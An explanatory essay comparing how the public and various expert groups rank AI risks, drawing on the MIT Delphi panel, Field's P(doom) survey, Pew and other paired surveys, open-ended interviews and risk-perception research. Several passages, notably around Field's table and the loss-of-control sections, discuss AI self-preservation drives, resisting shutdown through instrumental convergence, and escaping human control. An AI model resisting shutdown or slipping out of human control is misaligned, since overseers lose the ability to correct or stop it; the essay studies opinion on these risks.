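Unemployment also fell outside the top five, but false information had more support than its own row in the table shows, because that row covers only false information that AI systems spread by accident. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are separate entries, and more than a fifth of the panel chose each. The share of experts who chose at least one of these two is between 22.1%, if everyone who chose the less popular entry also chose the other, and 43.7%, if no one chose both. The higher figure is far above the share who chose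 weapons and cyberattacks, so false information, one of the public's leading worries, might also have topped the experts' list if the researchers had divided the risks differently.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Axios' report opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions," but the experts gave probabilities for something much broader. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, experts had to rate severity by whichever kind of harm reached the highest level. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and so would a total surveillance state. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

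The scale also allows two experts with the same forecast to give different answers. It labels a loss of $100 billion "economic collapse," although that is a tiny fraction of annual US output. If AI put a million people out of work for two years and each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total loss would be $100 billion. An expert who went by the number would call that a catastrophe, while one who went by the label would not. This makes the 11% for inequality and unemployment hard to interpret.

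Panelists raised other difficulties. One, writing about discrimination, doubted that modest measures could keep the damage under $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. It isn't clear whether other experts also added up yearly losses or pictured a single disaster. Another panelist wondered whether to measure harm against a world without AI, citing a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants and some die waiting. But without the formula, doctors might rely on an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover.

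The probabilities can't be combined either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining them, because the categories overlap and the risks may affect one another. In an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a coauthor of the study, describes competition as a risk that creates other risks. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it to shut down a power grid, the same disaster would count under both competitive dynamics and cyberattacks.

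### Who was on the panel

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions panelists from the AI safety institutes in Britain and South Korea, as well as risk managers at banks and other large companies, professors and government policymakers. Only nine panelists reported working for a frontier AI company. The panel is a broader group than safety researchers, because it includes people who work on discrimination or privacy, but a narrower one than AI experts as a whole, most of whom don't specialize in risk.

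The panelists also chose to take part. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, which led to 163 participants. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Someone who thinks AI risk is overblown has little reason to answer three rounds of questions about it, and the researchers acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

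Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. Environmental harm had 34 raters, inequality and unemployment had 66, and misalignment had 125. The groups overlapped considerably, since the average panelist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks.

Averages also hide disagreement. A mean of 17% for misalignment could come from 125 people who all put the chance near 17%, or from a fifth of them at 65% and the rest at 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how many points to put on the catastrophic level. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no track record to guide an estimate.

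The panel agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and for most risks at least 90% of the answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Governments and regulators received similarly high ratings. Some experts dissented, including one who compared AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers held responsible for stabbings would end up selling only blunt ones. Still, a lawmaker can rely more on the panel's view that developers and regulators should bear these duties than on any of its probability estimates.

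The researchers differ in how much weight they give those probabilities. Their paper describes the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies. It also argues that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cites guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. Dam engineers can check their estimates against a long record of dam failures, but the panel had no such record for many of its risks. In MIT Sloan's press release, coauthor Neil Thompson calls the findings "a call to arms." Slattery's description to Burnham is easier to defend, since he says that experts think the risks are worth attention now and that the study doesn't claim they will definitely happen.

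### How safety researchers differ from other AI experts

The Delphi study doesn't report safety researchers' answers separately, but Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) does. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

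| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
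| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They differ far more on whether people could simply switch it off. Safety researchers firmly reject that idea, while the other groups are unsure. Judging by these answers, the groups disagree more about whether people would stay in control of a system that resisted them than about whether such a system could exist. Safety researchers are also much less inclined to think AGI is too distant to worry about.

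The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. But each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, with which Field is also affiliated. The gap of 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is too large to be due to chance, even with seven people, but those seven may not resemble safety researchers at OpenAI or in a government institute.

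Low response rates are a problem for the other groups too. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those who did may have had stronger views about AI safety, in either direction, than those who didn't.

Field thinks the disagreement arises because many experts don't know the arguments. In the sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. The paper's abstract says only 21% of experts had heard of it at all, which is inconsistent with the 63% figure. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such terms, and Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help.

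Learning AI safety concepts might make people more worried about AI, but worry could just as easily lead people to learn the concepts. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI, and a fellowship in AI safety teaches the field's vocabulary. Safety researchers also knew somewhat less about standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that their fears come from too little contact with real systems. A better test would be to explain the safety concepts to a random half of a group of skeptics and see whether their views changed.

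### What AI authors and forecasters expect

Older surveys cover larger or differently chosen groups. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Field says roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The survey asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and 38% to 51% of respondents gave them at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents don't work on safety, so their answers are better evidence than safety researchers' own answers that the worry extends beyond the safety field.

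The respondents' other concerns were closer to the public's. More than half thought each of six possible developments warranted substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. But the survey dates from 2023, so it cannot reflect anything AI agents have done since.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to correct for the possibility that specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, which came from the AI specialists. The superforecasters put the chance at about 0.4%. Both groups answered the same question, so a difference in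 definitions can't explain the gap.

It is hard to say which group to believe. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may be poor preparation for judging a technology without precedent. The specialists know the technology better but, like safety researchers, chose to work on its risks.

Forecasters' estimates for 2030 are far lower than the Delphi panel's. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments, compared with their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap arises because one tournament used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 20% would meet it if the platforms' figure were 2%. The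 platform question they cite also counts a disaster with a thousand deaths, far below the panel's threshold of a million.

### When to write "experts think"

Readers can use a claim about what experts think only if they know who the experts were, what the survey asked them, what counted as harm, and by what date. To make "Experts see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" comparable with a poll, a writer could say that specialists in AI risk who volunteered for a 2025 survey gave an average estimate of 21% for the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030.

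A writer can reasonably refer to "AI experts" without saying which ones only when different groups of experts give similar answers. All three groups in Field's survey leaned toward thinking that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the large survey of AI authors suggests the same. But the groups disagree about whether those risks are overstated, so a writer reporting on that question has to name the group. The same caution applies to Pew's surveys, whose AI experts are not a sample of safety researchers.

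The Delphi panel supports the claim that specialists in AI risk rank misuse and concentrated power near the top, but not the claim that they rank loss of control first. Safety researchers may well rank it first, but Field didn't ask them to rank risks, and the Delphi study didn't count safety researchers separately.

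## Putting public and expert views on one scale

Many of the differences between a public poll's ranking of concerns and an expert survey's ranking come from how the surveys were designed. Deepfakes ranked first in YouGov's spring poll, while weapons and cyberattacks were the Delphi panel's most common top concern. But the panel's list had no entry called "deepfakes," so an expert who feared them had to choose among fraud, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality.

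The time horizons differ too. The Delphi panel looked ahead to 2030, Gallup asked about jobs over the next ten years, and Pew asked about the next twenty. Suppose an economist expects AI to take few jobs before 2030 but millions by 2045. She would give the Delphi researchers a low estimate of job losses and tell Pew that she expects fewer jobs. If the time horizons were ignored, her two answers would look like a disagreement between two people.

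Asking the public and experts the same question helps only if each sample represents its group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded question from the 2023 survey of AI authors to an audience at Harvard. It asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI authors, whose median was 5%. People who attend such an event are unusual, so this gap doesn't show that the public is three times as worried as AI researchers. Better evidence comes from studies that recruited both groups more broadly and asked them the same questions at about the same time.

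### What Pew found when it asked both groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and another of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had presented at or written papers for one of 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to business and ethics.

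Both groups rated seven concerns on the same five-point scale. The table adds the shares who were "extremely" and "very" concerned, so rounding may put a figure off by a point.

| Concern | Public | Experts | Public minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% | 13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | −4 |
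| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | 6 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 31 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The public and experts disagree most about jobs, partly because their forecasts differ. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expected more, compared with 39% and 19% of experts. But experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers: 62% expected fewer jobs for them, while 33% of the public did.

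The experts were also much more positive about AI in general. Only 15% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Judging from the experts' results, about seven in ten of them were men, and men worry less about AI, but this explains little of the gap. Among women alone, 24% of experts and 55% of the public were more concerned than excited.

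None of the seven items covers children, loss of control or extinction. The closest is a separate question about how likely AI is to cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% thought this extremely or very likely, and 18% thought it not too likely or not at all likely. Among experts, the figures were 20% and 46%. "Major harm" could mean a series of fatal accidents or human extinction, so the answers are weak evidence of views on existential risk. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI experts as a whole are trying to alarm a complacent public.

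The two groups were much closer on regulation. Among the public, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 56% of experts.

These figures are two years old. The public has since become more pessimistic about jobs, and experts' views may have changed too, so the 31-point gap may be out of date.

### How similar are the two rankings?

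Percentages show how far apart the groups are on each concern. To see whether they put the concerns in a similar order, a researcher can use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of concerns, d is the difference between the public's rank and the experts' rank for one concern, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out, and makes one big difference count for more than several small ones. The rest of the formula scales the result so that identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

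Take the four concerns that feature most in Pew's summary of its findings:

| Concern | Public's rank | Experts' rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Less connection between people | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Job loss | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Bias | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.4, which suggests a fairly weak resemblance. With all seven concerns, the squared differences add up to 18 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (7 × 48), or about 0.68. The groups look more alike because both put impersonation and the misuse of personal information near the top. Leaving out bias raises ρ further, to 0.83.

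Bias lowers the rank correlation substantially, even though exactly 55% of each group were highly concerned about it, because 55% is the public's lowest figure and the experts' fourth highest. Job loss, where the groups are 31 points apart, barely affects the correlation because it is near the bottom of both lists. A rank correlation compares only the order of concerns, so a calm group and a frightened one with the same priorities would correlate perfectly.

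The result is also sensitive to small differences in the survey figures. In the four-item example, the public's figures for connection, jobs and bias are 57%, 56% and 55%, and the survey's margin of error is 1.6 points. If the experts' order stays the same, rearranging those three items can give any result from 0.2 to 1. With seven items, the public's bottom four are within three points of one another, and rearranging them gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.89. The longer list is therefore more reliable, but neither result is precise enough to report to two decimal places.

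The concerns missing from the list matter even more. Pew could have added loss of control as an eighth concern. If the public had ranked it last, and a group of safety researchers had ranked it first but agreed with Pew's experts about the order of the other seven, the correlation between the public's ranking and the researchers' would have been 0.12, so adding one item would have made two fairly similar rankings almost unrelated.

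### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about loss of control. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity." About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of them based in Germany, each rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random. For each statement, they judged how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers dropped a question about harm to society because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk.

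The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25 against 13) but less risky (19 against 35). They also rated them as more useful (15 against −5) and less negative overall (−4 against −20). The experts' lower concern therefore does not come from expecting little of AI.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
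|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 | 40 | 18 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

The public's and experts' average ratings were strongly correlated across all 71 scenarios, with a Pearson correlation of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. Both groups rated criminal misuse as the highest risk, but the experts were more worried than the public about favoritism toward certain groups of people.

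The result for jobs may be consistent with Pew's, even though the German experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and rated the risk about the same. The experts also leaned toward thinking that AI would create many jobs (16), which the public doubted (−31). An expert who expects both could reasonably tell Pew that the total won't fall. Expecting both may also be why the experts' overall verdict on AI destroying many jobs was close to neutral (3), while the public's was clearly negative (−34).

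The public was more worried than the experts about loss of control. It leaned toward expecting AI that humans can no longer control, while the experts leaned against. The public ranked this scenario eighth of 71 by risk, slightly above the destruction of many jobs. This ranking conflicts with the common view that the public is too concerned about jobs to think about losing control of AI.

The ratings for extinction are harder to interpret. Brauner and colleagues' discussion describes the public as more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but their table shows the reverse, with overall values of −43 from the public and −81 from the experts. The public's score probably doesn't mean that ordinary Germans are only moderately opposed to human extinction. The public's averages were generally closer together than the experts', perhaps because many people avoided the ends of the scale,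 and this could also explain part of the gap in likelihood ratings. It can't easily explain the result on control, because the public rated that scenario as slightly more likely than its average scenario, while the experts rated it as much less likely than theirs.

Each scenario also had few expert ratings. The 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, which gave a typical scenario about 25 ratings, so a difference of 20 points could be due to chance. The label "expert" also overstates the knowledge of 62 of the 119, who described themselves only as "well-informed" or as having "basic knowledge."

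Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does when judging AI. When they compared people with one another, benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall judgments and about twice as much in the public's. But when they compared scenarios instead, risk carried almost the same weight in both groups. The finding that experts see less risk is therefore firmer than the finding that they give it less weight.

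### Separating likelihood from damage

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed about 400 registered US voters and 120 people who had published papers at three leading machine learning conferences. The survey took place in October 2023 and covered 18 risks from advanced AI, including monopolies, job losses, terrorist attacks, a war between the United States and China, and human extinction. Respondents used one slider to rate how likely each risk was "in the next decade or two" and another to rate how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic."

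Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both sliders. The paper reports the gaps as regression coefficients, 0.31 for likelihood and 0.65 for impact. If these are on the log-odds scale, as is standard for the type of model the paper describes, voters would rate a risk about 58% likely where experts rated it 50% likely, and would rate an impact about 66 out of 100 where experts rated it 50. The groups seem to disagree more about how bad the harms would be than about how likely they are.

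The two groups again ranked the risks in a similar order. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. Existential risks here included a dystopia run by AI and the collapse of civilization, as well as extinction. Voters still rated existential risks as more likely than experts did. They also thought misuse, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, would be especially damaging compared with other risks.

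This result is easy to read backwards because the paper's text and the caption of its main chart contradict each other about which half of the chart shows voters. The coefficients show that the public is more worried on both counts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same finding from what is evidently the same study.

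Gruetzemacher and colleagues also examined which risk estimates were correlated. Voters who considered misuse likely also tended to consider geopolitical trouble likely, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Experts' estimates for different risks were less closely related. Voters may see one danger as leading to the next, which would encourage those who hope that worry about everyday harm carries over to catastrophic risk. Another possible explanation is that some voters gave high estimates for every risk.

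The expert sample is this study's main weakness. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors, and fewer than 2% took part, although they were offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work. Those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually keen to defend it.

### Matching the public's worries to the Delphi categories

The Delphi study has the most detailed list from experts, but it didn't survey the public, so anyone who uses it to compare public and expert views has to match the public's worries to its categories by hand.

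| Public worry | Closest Delphi categories | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | loss of privacy | fits |
| Bias | discrimination | fits |
| Terrorists or hackers using AI | weapons and cyberattacks | fits |
| Job loss | inequality and unemployment | fits, but shares the category with inequality |
| Impersonation and deepfakes | fraud and scams; disinformation and influence | splits |
| False information | false information; disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality | splits |
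| Loss of control | misalignment; dangerous capabilities | splits |
| Less connection between people | overreliance and unsafe use, in part | no clear category |
| Harm to children | overreliance, toxic content, fraud and others | no category of its own |

When a worry is split across several categories, the figure for any one of them will understate experts' concern about it. Voice cloning, for example, belongs under fraud when it is used to ask a grandmother for money, but under disinformation when it is used to fake a candidate's speech. Loss of control is affected too, because an expert who chose "dangerous capabilities" might have been thinking of terrorists or of an AI system that nobody could stop.

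The Delphi categories do not appear to include one for harm to children, although this is among the public's main worries. They mostly sort harms by what goes wrong rather than by who is harmed. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot would probably come under "overreliance and unsafe use," along with a doctor who trusts a faulty diagnosis. The panel's ratings for that category therefore don't show how worried experts are about teenagers in particular.

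Saeri and colleagues did ask separately who was vulnerable. Their experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. The second group combines members of the public, consumers and employees, so it doesn't separate out children either. The study therefore can't show that experts care less about children than parents do.

Some expert categories, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, have no obvious counterpart among the public's main worries. Both are causes of harm, and pollsters more often ask about the harm itself. Someone who fears a cyberattack may well agree that competition between AI companies makes one more likely, but a poll only about cyberattacks won't record that view.

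All these matches are judgment calls. In a careful study, several people would make them independently and report where they disagreed. Better still, a pollster could ask a sample of the public about the 24 categories, described in plain language.

### Which experts the familiar gap describes

In the paired surveys, AI experts at large were mostly less worried than the public, even about catastrophic harm. This contradicts the common description of the gap as one between experts who fear extinction and a public that fears for its jobs. Pew's experts were less worried than the public about five of seven concerns and thought major harm to humans less likely. Experts in the other two surveys saw less risk on average, and rated AI's destruction of humanity or other existential risks as less likely than the public did. The exceptions are mostly present-day harms, such as inaccurate information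 in Pew's survey and favoritism in the German one.

The familiar description fits safety researchers much better, mainly on loss of control. Misuse and false information worry both the public and the Delphi panel, but Field found that safety researchers differ greatly from other experts on loss of control. The public seems to find loss of control plausible but rarely puts it first. If so, safety researchers disagree with the public about how high the danger ranks, and with many other experts about whether it is likely at all.

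This conclusion is partly inference, because none of the three paired surveys reports safety researchers' answers separately, and Field surveyed very few of them and no members of the public. Asking all three groups in the same month about Pew's seven concerns, plus loss of control and harm to children, would test it directly.

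## Why the two lists differ: interviews, open answers and research on risk perception

A poll can show that someone is very worried about job loss without showing why, or whether she would have thought of it on her own. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, show both better. In the studies that report a figure, between 7% and 20% of people raise something like loss of control unprompted, but many don't mean what safety researchers mean by it.

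### What people say when nobody gives them a list

For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Civiqs asked an American online panel "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analyzed 4,565 typed answers. Civiqs used AI to help sort the answers into 11 themes, had staff check the results, and counted each person only under the worry they expressed most strongly. Mistakes and false information came first (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), a lack of control and regulation (12%) and dependence on AI (11%). Jobs came fifth (9%), just ahead of AI becoming autonomous (8%).

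The word "unsafe" probably contributed to that near tie, because it describes a killer robot better than a layoff. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports a February survey that asked 1,741 voters how they expected AI to change things in the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or concentrated wealth, the most common theme. False information and declining skills came next. Loss of control isn't among the themes reported, but someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2040 had no reason to mention it when asked about the next five years. Change Research doesn't explain how it sorted the answers, so its ranking deserves less weight than Civiqs's.

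Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% of adults surveyed in 2025 rated AI's risks for society as high. When asked for their main reason, 27% of that group said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, 18% mentioned accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Job loss isn't one of the four reasons in Pew's summary. The wording of an open question steers people toward some worries and away from others, even without a list of answers to choose from.

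The largest of these studies, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, comes from the AI company Anthropic. The company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week of December 2025. Claude also sorted the answers, and each person could count under several concerns. The most common were unreliable output (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). Only 3% raised harm to children and other vulnerable groups, although harm to children ranks high when pollsters ask about it specifically.

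The order of worries varied by region. East Asians talked more than others about losing the ability to think for themselves, and North Americans talked more about weak governance. Worry about jobs was less common in sub-Saharan Africa (18%) than in North America (25%). But the interviewees had all chosen to use Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, so their answers are probably more favorable to AI than those of other people in their regions would be.

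YouGov also used an AI interviewer, which asked 1,184 Americans up to 12 questions each in April 2026. It opened by asking what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The participants had agreed to chat with an AI system, and YouGov warns that they don't represent the country. An AI system sorted the conversations into 13 themes. The most common was AI's everyday usefulness, which 63% of participants discussed, while 32% discussed companies' responsibility and 29% discussed jobs. The table compares how often something close to loss of control came up in each study.

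| Study | Who answered | Answers counted per person | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civiqs | US online panel | one | AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults who rate AI's risks as high | main reason | people's ability to control AI | 17%, or about 10% of all adults |
| Anthropic | Claude users worldwide | several | existential risk | 6.7% |
| YouGov | Americans willing to talk to an AI interviewer | several | long-term existential risk | 20% |

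YouGov's figure is the highest partly because people have more chances to raise a subject in a long conversation than in a single typed answer. Its category is also broad, covering weapons and shifts in power as well as loss of control. YouGov illustrates the category with a quote from a man who says only that AI may change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which an enthusiast could also say. Still, the people who raised this theme returned to it about six times each on average.

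### What people mean by losing control

Some people describe much the same danger as safety researchers, often by referring to movies. Civiqs says that a large number of its respondents mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet, the film's computer network that attacks humanity. One respondent said of superintelligence that "we will serve it, or it will get rid of us." A software engineer told Anthropic's interviewer, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, and few people outside the field use the word that way.

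Other people fear losing control over companies. One man Pew quotes on this theme predicts that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." Civiqs puts such answers in a separate category for weak control and regulation, which 12% of respondents mention. A researcher who merged this category with the one for autonomous AI would report that 20% of respondents fear losing control, instead of 8%.

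For others, worries about control concern their own lives. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examines posts by chatbot users, which show how people talk but not how many feel the same way. Under the heading of control, it includes a person left "genuinely terrified" by experts' discussions of AI risk, as well as people who want to know whether their embarrassing chats will ever disappear. Anthropic's category of human autonomy covers people who become passive or have AI forced on them. All of this is closer to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their leverage without any AI system rebelling or resisting being switched off.

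### Longer interviews and citizens' panels

*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts and the public held similar views of AI, expressed in slightly different words. The researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. They asked what came to mind on hearing "AI," whether people trusted it, what worried them and what single word they would choose to describe it, then looked for recurring ideas in the answers. Both groups kept returning to what separates people from machines and to the ethics of those who build and use AI. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, both thought that AI systems reflect their creators' values and biases, and wanted human oversight where the stakes are high.

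The similarity may be partly due to the sample. Jensen and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and none was over 60. The experts were not chosen for their work on catastrophic risk. The interviews are good evidence that ordinary people and AI professionals share a moral vocabulary, but they can't show whether safety researchers share it.

Citizens' panels, unlike interviews, require participants to agree on priorities. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a panel in French-speaking Switzerland, run by a research center at a technical university in Lausanne. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 completed a survey. Of these, 177 volunteered for the assembly, and a weighted lottery chose 40 who roughly matched the population in age, sex, education and politics. They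 met for four days in November 2025.

In the survey beforehand, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Malicious use (81%) and deepfakes and disinformation (77%) concerned more people. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The published shares of answers imply that roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

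The assembly settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labeling of human and AI creations, and responsible practices. None of them is about losing control of AI. The participants came closest to that concern in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. The agenda may partly explain this, because the program lists no session on catastrophic risk. A professor taught the participants how AI works and what resources it needs, and politicians discussed digital sovereignty, governance and data security. A proposal for retraining workers is also easier to draft than one for keeping control of a superintelligence.

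A representative jury of 24 people in Ireland reached a similar principle on the narrower subject of AI in healthcare. The jury met from September to December 2024, and its 25 recommendations rest on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

### What makes a risk frightening

In the 1970s, psychologists tried to explain why people accept some dangers calmly and demand protection from others that kill fewer people. In their approach, known as the psychometric model, volunteers rate the riskiness of a long list of activities and technologies. They also rate each one on traits such as whether people choose to take the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is and how many people it could kill at once. Researchers then look for traits that tend to go together, and find that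 most reduce to two dimensions.

Research on risk perception describes two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a danger that they can't control, that could cause a catastrophe, or that falls on people who get none of the benefits. Dangers are unfamiliar when they are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Dread explains more than unfamiliarity does about which risks people want reduced. Control matters even when the more controllable risk is larger. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* notes that people may accept higher risks from smoking or skiing than from food additives or commercial flights.

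Loss of control over AI should score high on both dimensions. It would be new, nobody could stop it, and it could kill a great many people, most of whom would never have agreed to the risk. A chatbot's wrong answer is more familiar, and a careful user can check it. The model therefore predicts that people will rate loss of control as a serious risk when asked about it.

The Swiss survey and the German public's high risk rating for uncontrollable AI both fit this prediction. American results fit less well. In late 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms for Anthropic's first Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents expressed worry about job loss most often (64%), and about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than about AI "going rogue."

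Dread can't explain why so few people mention loss of control unprompted. A better explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) found that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones such as diabetes. Anyone who has caught a chatbot making things up has an example ready when a pollster asks what is unsafe about AI, but most people's only example of loss of control is a film.

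### Nuclear power, radon and global warming

Slovic and colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business and professional club, and 15 specialists in risk assessment. The groups agreed about a good deal, including the dangers of motor vehicles and handguns. But the League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the club members ranked it eighth and the specialists twentieth.

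The specialists' ratings of risk closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. They still ranked it first for risk because of what might happen in a disastrous year, so they meant something different by "risk" than the specialists did.

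With AI, the roles are partly reversed. Safety researchers now worry about a disaster that has never happened, while much of the public worries about harm that people can already see. So a general inability to take unprecedented catastrophes seriously can't explain the public's ranking.

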